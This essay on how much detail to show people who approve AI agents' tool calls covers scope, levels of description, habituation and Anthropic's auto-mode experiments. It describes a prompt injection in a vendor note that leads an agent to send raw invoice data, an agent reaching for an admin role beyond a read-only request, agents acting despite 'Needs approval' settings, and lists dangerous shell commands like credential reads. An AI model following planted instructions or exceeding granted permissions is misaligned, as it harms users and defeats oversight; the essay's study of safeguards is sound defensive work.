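# How much detail to show people who approve an AI agent's actions

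## What an approver is asked to decide

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as a compound system that contains one or more AI models and acts in an environment. The agent acts through tools, which are programs that search an inbox, write a file or run a command. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Since some tool calls delete data, spend money or send information to outsiders, many agents stop before certain calls and wait for a person to allow or refuse them. That person is the approver, usually the person who set the task. It is hard to design what the approver sees, because a full technical account tends to go unread and a short summary can leave out the part that does the harm.

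### From request to execution

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. Many agents begin by showing a plan, a list of intended steps. Here the plan might be to open the invoices, match them against payments, write the totals to a file, and send the file to the auditor. The steps look sensible, so the user lets the agent start.

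The agent then works through a series of tool calls, and each step is recorded in a trace. It opens a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted text worded as an instruction (a prompt injection). The agent follows the instruction and copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. When the agent is ready to send the file, the software pauses it and displays a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve this one tool call. A bare prompt would show little more than "Send report.csv to the external auditor?" with yes and no buttons. If the user clicks yes, the mail tool sends the raw rows, and they can't be recalled.

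Nothing in that prompt is false. The user permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The breach lies in how the file was created several steps earlier, which is why Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. Showing the approver the entire trace would supply the missing fact, but the approver would still have to work out which earlier events bear on the present one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer has to follow, all of which arrives faster than a person can properly review: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects and the arguments it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other modules and the content it produces.

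The approver decides whether the action could do harm and whether the user asked for it. An action that goes beyond the request is overreach, which can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which someone asked Claude Code, its coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing. The agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An approver who checked only that the command was valid would have approved it.

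People who use these tools seem to weigh both matters. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, about 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 67% said they are less likely to grant a request that does not fit the task. Because these are self-reports, they are better evidence of what people intend to do than of what they actually do.

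### Two meanings of granularity

Designers use "granularity" for two separate choices about an approval. Scope is how many actions one decision covers, from a single tool call to a whole plan. Level of description is whether the screen describes those actions by command, operation, effect or purpose. Either can change without the other, as an invented set of prompts for the invoice task shows.

| | One tool call | Whole plan |
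|---|---|---|
| Described by command | `send_mail --to auditor --attach report.csv` | A script listing every command, from opening the invoices to sending the mail |
| Described by purpose | "Give the auditor the figures for the review" | "Reconcile the invoices and report the totals" |

Approving the script takes one decision but a lot of reading. Someone who approves the single purpose has almost nothing to read, and nothing about raw rows, but has to decide again at the next step.

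Keeping the two apart matters for reading the evidence. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans put to them and only 3% of individual permission prompts, by Anthropic's count, and it is tempting to conclude that a wider scope makes people more careful. But the plans come as prose and many of the prompts as command text, so the comparison changes scope and description together. (People may also reject a plan simply because they would like the work done another way.)

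Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe a "loose coupling" between what people approve and what the screen shows. In the products they examined, a file edit tends to come with a line-by-line view of the changes, and a plan with an abstract outline. A single command, the most common thing to approve, usually appears as one raw line. These are design habits, and nothing technical prevents a product from explaining a single command more fully.

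### How products set the scope

Wang and colleagues analysed 21 production agents as they stood in April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the 21 agents paused during a task to get a person's approval. The survey found these scopes:

| Scope | What one decision covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Command | One literal command | Claude Code, Manus, Cursor, Windsurf |
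| Tool call | One use of a named tool | LangChain, ChatGPT Actions |
| Plan or checkpoint | The steps ahead, or the work up to a set point | Devin |
| Session | Everything of a given kind until the session ends | Copilot CLI |
| Depends on risk | Only actions that cross a boundary | Codex |

Devin, a coding agent, has one checkpoint for the plan and a later one for the finished code change. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer. Under its "on-request" policy, it stops for approval only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox.

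The approver's options vary as much as the scope. The simplest interface has two buttons, allow and deny. The most common production design adds an "always allow" button. Some products let an approver attach comments or changes to an approval, as Devin does for plans. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers approve, edit and reject, plus a fourth option, respond, for tools used to ask the user a question. With "edit", the approver can change the recipient of an email before it goes out. With "reject", the call does not run and the approver's feedback goes back to the agent. In the invoice case, "reject" would be the useful button, since the approver could write "totals only" and have the agent rebuild the file. The approver could do this only if something on the screen had revealed the file's contents.

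"Always allow" deserves some suspicion because an approver who clicks it while looking at one command also authorises later ones that nobody has seen yet. Wang and colleagues note that each such click widens what the agent may do without asking, and they found only two systems with any way to narrow it again. The buttons for refusing can also be too coarse. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach behind it.

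One of the survey's conclusions is now out of date. Wang and colleagues wrote in April that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. In August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews tool calls in place of the user. If it blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex can also send its approval requests to a reviewing agent, but the user is still the default reviewer.

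This makes the remaining human decisions more important. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, a user reviewing a finished plan in Claude Code can approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it but review each edit by hand, or keep planning. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. If the user continues in auto mode, the plan may be the last thing a person reads before the work is done, whereas reviewing each edit by hand leaves many more decisions to make.

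Agents do not always follow the permissions shown on their settings pages. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that came under a permission setting, and they found no way to grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no chance to approve or deny anything and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". These products change quickly and may behave differently now.

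### Measuring good and bad approvals

To compare ways of showing an action, researchers need to count mistakes, and an approver can make two kinds. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised proposals that approvers allow. The legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, authorised proposals that they allow. A good interface pushes the first down and keeps the second up. Take an invented test with 100 proposals, of which 20 are harmful and 80 harmless:

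| Interface | Harmful allowed | Harmless allowed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 12 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 60% | 95% | 84 |
| Fuller prompt | 6 of 20 | 68 of 80 | 30% | 85% | 82 |
| Alarming prompt, everyone refuses | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| No prompt, everything runs | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 100% | 80 |

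The alarming prompt has an unsafe approval rate of zero, but it is useless because the agent can no longer do anything. Hossain and colleagues therefore report the two rates together.

The last column shows why a single accuracy figure is also inadequate. The short prompt yields more correct decisions than the fuller one, even though it lets through twice as much harm, because most of the proposals are harmless. Moving to the fuller prompt stops six more harmful actions and blocks eight more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if the average harmful action is more than about one and a third times as bad as a needless refusal, which is surely true of a leaked customer file but may not be true of an unwanted change to a scratch file.

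The mix of proposals also differs between experiments and ordinary work. Half of the proposals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were malicious, which makes measurement efficient but is far more than an approver would see on a normal working day. An approver who sees one bad request in several hundred prompts has much less reason to keep checking carefully.

### Habituation

Habituation is the loss of attention to a prompt after seeing it many times. An approver who has clicked "allow" on fifty harmless requests reasonably expects the next one to be harmless too, and starts to click before reading. Writers on agents often call this approval fatigue. A third of the practitioners who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. At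 the extreme, users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, links 80 of them to automatic approval, including "YOLO mode", in which every action runs without a prompt. Some users accept the risk of automatic approval because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

A high approval rate does not prove habituation, though, since an attentive person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. The best long-run data have the same problem. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviewing experience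 to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply grown lenient. But the agents may have improved, which would justify more trust and fewer comments, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality to rule that out. They lean towards habituation, and the fall in comments gives them some support, though reviewing finished code is slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt.

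### Who the approver is

Most of the research concerns software developers, who are the approvers best able to read a command. Yet fewer than half of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they read permission requests carefully; a third skim them, and a fifth approve by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. This matters because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code they review.

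An office worker whose agent handles email and documents is in a different position. Wang and colleagues observe that raw command or call text usually lets technical users judge an action but not other people. This approver can check a recipient, an amount or the contents of an attachment, if the prompt shows them. A clinician can spot a wrong dose or the wrong patient at a glance, and may have no idea which records a database query will alter. Health care is also a setting where people may see more prompts than elsewhere: in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, Claude Code sessions start by default in the mode that asks a person before most edits and commands. (Many of the people at those keyboards are presumably programmers, not doctors.)

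The infrastructure engineer, who looks after servers and databases, can understand the command and still lack information they need to decide, such as whether it will run on a test system or the live one. Anthropic is confident in automated review but still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

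## One action, several descriptions: command, operation, effect and purpose

Every description of an action leaves something out, so the engineer's problem also arises with descriptions other than commands. The four levels of description that matter for approvals are command, operation, effect and purpose, and each requires the writer to know different things.

The command is the exact text the machine will run, with every argument filled in. The operation is the kind of act the command performs and the kind of thing it acts on, such as deleting records or sending a file. Anyone with the tool's manual can work out the operation from the command alone. The effect is what the command will change. Working that out also requires knowing the state of the system when the command runs, since identical commands can have different effects. The purpose is the reason for the change. It can't be determined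 from the command or the state of the system, so it has to come from a person or from the agent's written explanation.

### A missing date condition

In an invented example, a hospital tests a new booking system by loading dummy appointments into it. The load runs twice by mistake, and the second run leaves 240 duplicates, all with the source label `import_b`. On Monday 9 March the clinics start booking real patients, and those bookings get the same label. A week later, when 1,310 real appointments have the label, a manager asks an agent to remove the duplicate test appointments. The agent writes a query that deletes everything labelled `import_b`, without limiting it to records created before 9 March. If the query runs, the system will delete 1,550 records, take 1,310 patients off the clinic lists and text each of them a cancellation.

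| Level | What the prompt would show | Can the approver see the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `DELETE FROM appointments WHERE source = 'import_b';` | Only by noticing that a condition is missing and knowing that real bookings share the label |
| Operation | "Delete appointment records by source label" | No |
| Effect | "Cancel 1,550 appointments, 1,310 of them for real patients" | Yes |
| Purpose | "Remove duplicate test appointments" | No |

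A useful test is to compare each line with what it would have been if the agent had written the query correctly. The purpose would be identical, and the operation nearly so, because the correct query also deletes appointment records. The command would have one more clause, `AND created < '2026-03-09'`, so the approver has to notice that this clause is missing. A good database programmer could easily approve the query, since it is valid and nothing in it shows that the clinics started using the label.

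Only the effect line looks clearly different, and whether it does depends on which facts it includes. "Delete 1,550 records" also describes the effect, but it would alarm only an approver who expected about 240.

### One act under many descriptions

The lines in the table can all be true of the same tool call, if the purpose is read as the reason for making it. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe argued that a person may know what they are doing under one description and not under another. *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life at the University of Notre Dame, reprints her example of a man sawing an oak plank that belongs to Smith. He may know that he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing Smith's plank, even though the two are the same action. Similarly, the hospital manager who clicks "allow" may know that the query removes duplicates but not that the same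 run cancels patients' appointments.

Donald Davidson added an account of how a reason can explain an action under one description but not another. In a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though the two were the same event. Davidson requires a reason for an action under a description *d* to consist of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under *d*, has that property.

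Approval seems to work the same way. The manager is in favour of removing test duplicates, and believes, from what is on the screen, that this query does it. Change the description to "cancel 1,310 patients' appointments" and the manager would refuse, although nothing about the query has changed. (Philosophers have disputed whether Davidson counts acts correctly. It makes no difference here, because the machine runs the query once however they count.)

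Anscombe also put the descriptions of an action in order. In her example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house's supply. When asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he answers that he is pumping. When asked why he is pumping, he answers, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, that he is replenishing the water supply. Anscombe (1957) summarised the order in *Intention* by saying that each description gives an intention in the action as described by the one before it.

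The hospital query has a chain of this kind. The agent runs the text to delete the records labelled `import_b`, deletes them to clear out the duplicates, and clears out the duplicates so that the clinic lists are right. The cancelled patients are not in this chain, because cancelling them is not a means to anything. An interface that explains an action by repeatedly answering "why?" will therefore get from the command to the purpose without showing the harm. To find the harm, someone has to ask what else the query will do.

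### Reasons from above, faults from below

Engineers met the same problem in the control rooms of power plants. Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, wrote about operators who faced thousands of instruments and, during a disturbance, hundreds of alarms. They described a plant at five levels of abstraction:

| Level | What it covers in a plant |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for, such as its production objectives |
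| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy and information |
| Generalised function | Standard processes, such as heat transfer or a control loop |
| Physical function | The electrical, mechanical and chemical workings of the equipment |
| Physical form | Material, shape and location |

In the hierarchy, the level above an item gives the reason for it, and the level below gives the means. According to Rasmussen and Lind, moving up a level removes detail but also adds information about how the parts below are supposed to work together. Nobody can work out a plant's proper output from the shape of its pipes, or tell from the query that the manager wanted 240 records gone.

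A system's purpose determines what it should do, while the state of its physical equipment explains why it malfunctions. An operator recognises a fault by comparing what should be happening with what is happening. A prompt that shows only the purpose gives the approver only the first half of that comparison, and one that shows only the command gives the second half in a form that is hard to read. "Expected about 240 test appointments; this will delete 1,550" gives both halves at the same level of description, so even a hurried reader can compare them. This requires a source for the expected figure, which the manager may never have known.

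Rasmussen and Lind distinguished abstraction from aggregation, which is how much of the system someone looks at at once. An operator can consider a single valve or the whole plant, and can think of either as hardware or as part of an energy balance. In practice, people tend to think of whole plants in terms of purpose and of components as hardware. Agent products follow the same pattern when they describe plans in prose and show single tool calls as command text.

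Their operators also learned that one or two convenient readings usually went with a given plant state, and acted on those instead of working out the state from all the instruments. Rasmussen and Lind call this shortcut very efficient, but disastrous when a fault changes how the system behaves, because the familiar readings then indicate the wrong state. An approver who remembers allowing last week's clean-up of `import_b` has learned a similar cue.

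*Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* argues that the hierarchy has methodological and conceptual problems, including vague definitions of the levels and of the relations between them. The four levels for approvals could have the same problem, since "delete a record" and "cancel an appointment" can look like two wordings of one thing. The difference is whether someone could write the description without looking at the system. Someone could write "delete a record" from the manual alone, but would need the system's data to write "cancel 1,310 patients' appointments".

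Research on how people think about their own actions may help predict which description an approver will have in mind. *What Do People Think They're Doing?* (Vallacher and Wegner, 1987) proposes that people who could describe an action at either a low or a high level tend to settle on the high one, and drop to a lower one when the action stops going smoothly. In one experiment, people who drank coffee from an awkward, heavy cup were more inclined than people with an ordinary cup to think of what they were doing as lifting and swallowing.

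The theory is about people's own actions, so applying it to approvers is a guess. If it does apply, most approvers who see both a command and a purpose will think about the purpose. No difficulty will draw their attention back to the command, because nothing has gone wrong yet at the moment of approval.

### Three things called intent

People who design approval screens often want them to show "the intent" of an action. The word covers three things, and in the hospital they come apart:

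- The user's purpose is what the person who set the task wants. The manager wants the 240 duplicates gone and, without having said so, wants every real patient left alone.
- The stated purpose is the reason that the agent's text gives: "Remove duplicate test appointments."
- The actual result is what the action would in fact achieve, which is an empty clinic list and 1,310 text messages.

The approver can judge an action's stated purpose only against the user's purpose. In the hospital example, the two match, so the action passes the check and the patients lose their appointments. Comparing the two purposes can't reveal that the action's actual result differs from its stated purpose.

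The stated purpose is still useful for exposing a misunderstood request. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to plan a business trip and gets a holiday, with scenic flights and a resort far from the meetings. A line that read "plan a relaxing break" would have shown the user the mistake faster than any amount of flight data. The stated purpose is less useful when the agent understands the request but acts wrongly on it, or when planted instructions have redirected the agent and its text still repeats the original task.

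Anscombe asked whether a person can settle what they intend just by saying what they intend. In her example, the man at the pump says that he knew about the poison but didn't care about it and was only doing his job. She did not think this settled what he intended. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) quotes her as writing that an enquiry into intention should first consider what a man actually does, which others would consider last. Speaks thinks that this may confuse how we find out about intentions with what intentions are. That is a fair objection in philosophy, but it hardly affects the approver, who only has to find out what the intention is.

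Her example is a shopping list. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but the man's says what to buy and the detective's records what was bought. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, whereas if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. The user's request is like the shopping list, and a description of a proposed action should be like the detective's list, in that it should match what the query will do. A prompt that describes the hospital query as "Remove duplicate test appointments" repeats the user's request as if it were a description of the query.

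Users never write down their purpose in full. Bansal and colleagues observe that in open-ended settings it may be impossible to list every behaviour that would count as harmful. The manager who asks for a clean-up doesn't think to add that the cardiology clinic must not be cancelled, but would recognise that condition immediately on seeing it broken. This is a good reason to show the effect to someone who knows what the request was for. It is also a reason to be careful when the approver is not the user, because the approver may know the user's purpose only from the same few words that the agent had.

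### What a description leaves out

Suppose a rule turns each concrete action, meaning a command together with the state of the system in which it runs, into the description shown on the screen. For any description *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of all concrete actions that the rule would describe as *d*. If every action in *S*(*d*) is harmless, an approver needs only *d*. If some are harmful and some harmless, an approver who reads only *d* cannot tell which kind is about to run, however carefully they read. They can only allow everything in the set, refuse everything in it, or choose at random.

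Davidson noted that when a man wants to turn on a light, any of an indefinitely large number of actions would satisfy that want, but the one he performs happens at a precise moment and in a particular way. Similarly, an approver who allows "Remove duplicate test appointments" accepts a set of possible actions, and the machine then runs one of them.

A finer description divides the set. Suppose that 100 different actions would all appear as "Remove duplicate test appointments", that 5 of them are harmful, and that allowing a harmful one costs 10 times as much as refusing a harmless one. Count a needless refusal as 1 unit. Allowing all 100 costs 50 units and refusing all 100 costs 95, so the best policy is to allow everything and put up with the harm. Now add a line about whether any patients lose an appointment:

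| What the approver reads | Actions | Harmful | Best response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose only | 100 | 5 | Allow | 50 |
| Purpose, and "no patients affected" | 94 | 0 | Allow | 0 |
| Purpose, and "cancels patients' appointments" | 6 | 5 | Refuse | 1 |

The total falls from 50 to 1. The one needless refusal might involve a clinic that really has closed. Over 100 prompts, the extra line saves an average of 0.49 units per prompt, so it is worth including if reading it burdens the approver less than about half as much as a needless refusal would.

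Another line of the same length could give the approver no help. Suppose the 100 actions ran on five servers, with 20 actions on each, one of them harmful. Adding the server's name wouldn't help the approver find the harmful actions, because the odds would be one in 20 on every server. Detail helps when it separates harmful actions from harmless ones. An ideal reader could ignore the server's name without effort, but real approvers spend attention on every line, and useless lines may cause them to miss the useful one.

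Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal, define abstraction similarly. An abstraction of a planning problem is a version with fewer constraints, so every solution to the original problem still solves it, and other plans do too. For example, dropping a bridge's weight limit keeps all the old routes and adds some that would break the bridge. The hospital's bad query is an abstraction of the correct one in nearly this sense, because it matches every record the correct query matches and 1,310 more.

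*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people think in abstractions of this kind when they compare plans. Twenty participants saw the best plan for each of four problems, such as delivering meat before it spoils or collecting rock data with a rover. They then learned of a new constraint that made the plan longer or the problem unsolvable, and explained why. This produced 160 explanations. For each reason given, the researchers removed the matching feature from the formal problem and checked whether the difference in quality went away. They could extract at least one abstraction from 151 of the explanations (94%).

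The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because any explanation that blamed a definite feature of the problem counted as using an abstraction, and it is hard to explain a delay without blaming something. The results of removing those features are more informative. Of the 265 abstractions, 159 named features whose removal eliminated the difference completely, 58 named features whose removal eliminated part of it, and 48 were irrelevant. In the satellite problem, for instance, many participants blamed the time it took to switch on and calibrate an extra instrument, but the satellite could do that while it was busy with something else. So people do readily pick out a few features and ignore the rest, but in this study about two in five of the features they picked did not fully account for the difference.

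Krarup and colleagues asked participants to explain plans, not to decide whether to allow them, and the participants had the whole problem in front of them. The result still counts against leaving the approver to find the important detail in a long description. It also suggests asking for causes, because 123 of the 160 explanations gave a reason for the difference, while the other 37 only described it. "Cancels 1,310 appointments because the query has no date limit" is the kind of sentence these participants produced unprompted.

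### From showing a risk to stopping it

Putting the right fact on the screen is only part of the job. For a prompt to stop a harmful action, the prompt has to show the risk, the approver has to notice it, and the approver then has to refuse. That gives a product:

P(catch) = P(the prompt shows the risk) × P(the approver notices it, if shown) × P(the approver refuses, if they noticed)

The numbers below are invented to show how the product behaves. They describe a mixed batch of harmful actions, not just the hospital query.

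| What the approver sees | Risk shown | Noticed, if shown | Refused, if noticed | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw command | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 14% |
| Bare summary | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Summary with essential facts | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 50% |

People catch equally few risks with the raw command and the bare summary. The command text contains nearly all of the risks, but few people find them, so making it more complete could raise its catch rate to 16% at most. The summary is easy to read but leaves out most of the risks, so its catch rate would be 18% even if everyone noticed everything in it. The third prompt shows slightly less than the command does and is slightly harder to read than the summary, but its catch rate is more than three times that of either.

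Two scenarios from Bansal and colleagues fail at different points in this product. In one, an agent that manages storage deletes old files, including important project documents, without alerting the user. In the other, an agent that runs a social media account sends its user dozens of updates a day, and the user overlooks one that mentions a rescheduled post, which will now coincide with a sensitive industry event. Both scenarios are illustrations, not data, and Bansal and colleagues leave the right level of detail as an open question. They suggest that it may depend on what the user already expects, with surprising steps deserving more explanation than routine ones. That seems right, but it would be hard for software to do. In the hospital case, the request and the operation were routine and only the effect was surprising, so the software would have to work out the effect before it could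 identify anything surprising to report.

The factors also depend on each other. Adding text to make a prompt more likely to show a risk will usually make people less likely to notice it. The factors also vary between people, so it is unsafe to multiply figures taken from different experiments. Suppose the prompt always shows the risk and half the approvers are experts, who notice it 40% of the time and then refuse 90% of the time. The other half are novices, who notice it 10% of the time and then refuse 40% of the time. The experts catch 36% of risks and the novices 4%, so the group catches 20%. Averaging each factor over the whole group and then multiplying gives 25% × 65%, or about 16%. This estimate is too low because experts are more likely both to notice the risk and to refuse once they have noticed it. The refusal rate therefore has to be measured among the people who noticed.

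The product leaves out harmless actions, so the legitimate approval rate has to be reported alongside it. The product also doesn't separate lucky refusals from informed ones. An approver who refuses the hospital query because it is nearly time to go home has protected 1,310 patients without noticing the problem.

Full detail omits the least, but it isn't necessarily the safest thing to show, because it can overwhelm the approver. Rasmussen and Lind's control rooms came close to showing everything, with one indicator for each sensor, and operators needed tricks to cope. A description can also be very detailed and still leave out what matters. Anscombe's description of the man at the pump includes the muscles contracting in his arm, the substances forming in his nerve fibres, the shadow he casts on a rockery and the rhythm of the clicking pump. Someone could add true details forever without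 mentioning the poison. Similarly, the complete text of the hospital query omits nothing about the command but doesn't mention the cancelled patients.

The objection is partly right. Whoever shortens a description has to decide what matters and can get it wrong, and if the same model writes the query and the summary, one mistake may make both wrong. Rasmussen and Lind warned of a similar problem in 1981. If a computer's processed display doesn't match the way operators think, they have to evaluate the computer's processing as well as the plant. These risks are a reason to keep the command available to anyone who wants to check the summary against it, but they don't mean everybody should read the command first.

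Ordinary users mostly can't judge commands or database operations, but they can judge many effects, so the purpose isn't the only thing worth showing them. A receptionist who has never seen a database query can understand "1,310 patients will get a cancellation text", and may well react faster than the programmer would, knowing how busy the phones will be in the morning. Whether a layperson can judge an effect depends more on whether it falls within their own work than on whether the action is technical. "Opens port 22 to all addresses" accurately describes an effect outside the receptionist's work, and it means nothing to them. "Anyone on the internet can try to log in to this computer" is clearer, but the person who looks after the computer still has to judge whether that is acceptable.

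## Judging the command text

People who manage computers for a living are the approvers most likely to understand a command. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code launched with approval prompts as its first safeguard because its average user was a developer who could read shell commands and judge the risk. Anthropic doesn't expect the same of people who use Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. It gives `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` as an example of a command they shouldn't have to judge.

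A developer can read this command from left to right. `find .` searches the current folder and every folder inside it, `-name "*.tmp"` selects the files whose names end in .tmp, and `-exec rm {} \;` permanently deletes them. So the developer knows that the command deletes files and which names it matches, but not how many files match or whether a colleague has saved something important under a name like that. They also have to read every part, because without `-name "*.tmp"` the command would look simpler but would delete every file it could reach.

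Even an expert can't judge a command from its text when the harm depends on something the text doesn't show. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an agent proposes `make clean && make` in two workspaces, and the command is harmful in only one of them. An approver who sees only the command can't tell which.

### One dangerous prompt per tester

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people judge commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

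Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, which makes the unsafe approval rate 86.4%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
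| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and about 5% of those it allowed. If a rejection by either the tester or auto mode had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

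Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The drop looks like habituation, but it could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

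Habituation within the session also explains little of the result. If testers had refused at the early rate throughout, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143, and 874 people would still have approved. Some testers may have already formed the habit of approving over months of using agents.

The study has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad approval. Anthropic did not compare different wordings of the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether a plain sentence would have worked better than a command. It also did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was making auto mode the default in the same announcement.

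Auto mode probably didn't reach 89% by blocking everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports an earlier test in which it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. Anthropic wrote then that someone who carefully reviewed every action would arguably be worse off switching to auto mode. The August experiment doesn't contradict that, because it measured what typical testers did rather than what careful ones can do.

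Some evidence from real work points the same way as the experiment. Anthropic had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and grade the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

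Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But Willison points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode defeats prompt injection.

Willison's post also reproduces a chart with the participants labelled "paid developers" in the caption, but Anthropic describes them as professional testers in the body of its announcement. The difference affects how to interpret the result, because some software testers rarely use a command line and could read the prompt carefully without seeing the danger.

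### Noticing, understanding or caring

Auto mode's score suggests that most of the commands contained enough information for a reviewer to refuse them. But auto mode had more to go on than the command, so its score doesn't prove this. The version that Anthropic described in March read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. By August, Anthropic had also given auto mode facts about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The testers may not have had all of this on their screens.

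However, Anthropic also tried a version that was given only the tool calls. It missed fewer dangerous actions than the version with the user's messages, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. So the text of a command seems to be a good guide to whether an action is dangerous, but a much poorer one to whether the user wants it.

The 910 testers who said yes may not have noticed the command, may have noticed it without understanding it, or may have understood it and not cared. Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

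Researchers had found problems with both attention and understanding long before agents existed. Felt and colleagues (2012) studied the permissions that Android users were asked to grant to apps, and Salerno and colleagues cite the study as evidence that users paid limited attention to the requests and had a limited understanding of them. Those requests were for access to protected resources, such as data on the phone, whereas a coding agent may ask for approval of a command it has just written.

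A browser game offers some evidence about understanding. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports more than 409,000 decisions by players who had a minute to approve or deny an agent's commands, and who knew that some of the commands were threats. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. The miss rate depended on the kind of threat:

| Kind of threat | Example | Missed |
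|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a job that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | `curl` to an unknown address | 33.4% |
| Reading outside the project | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

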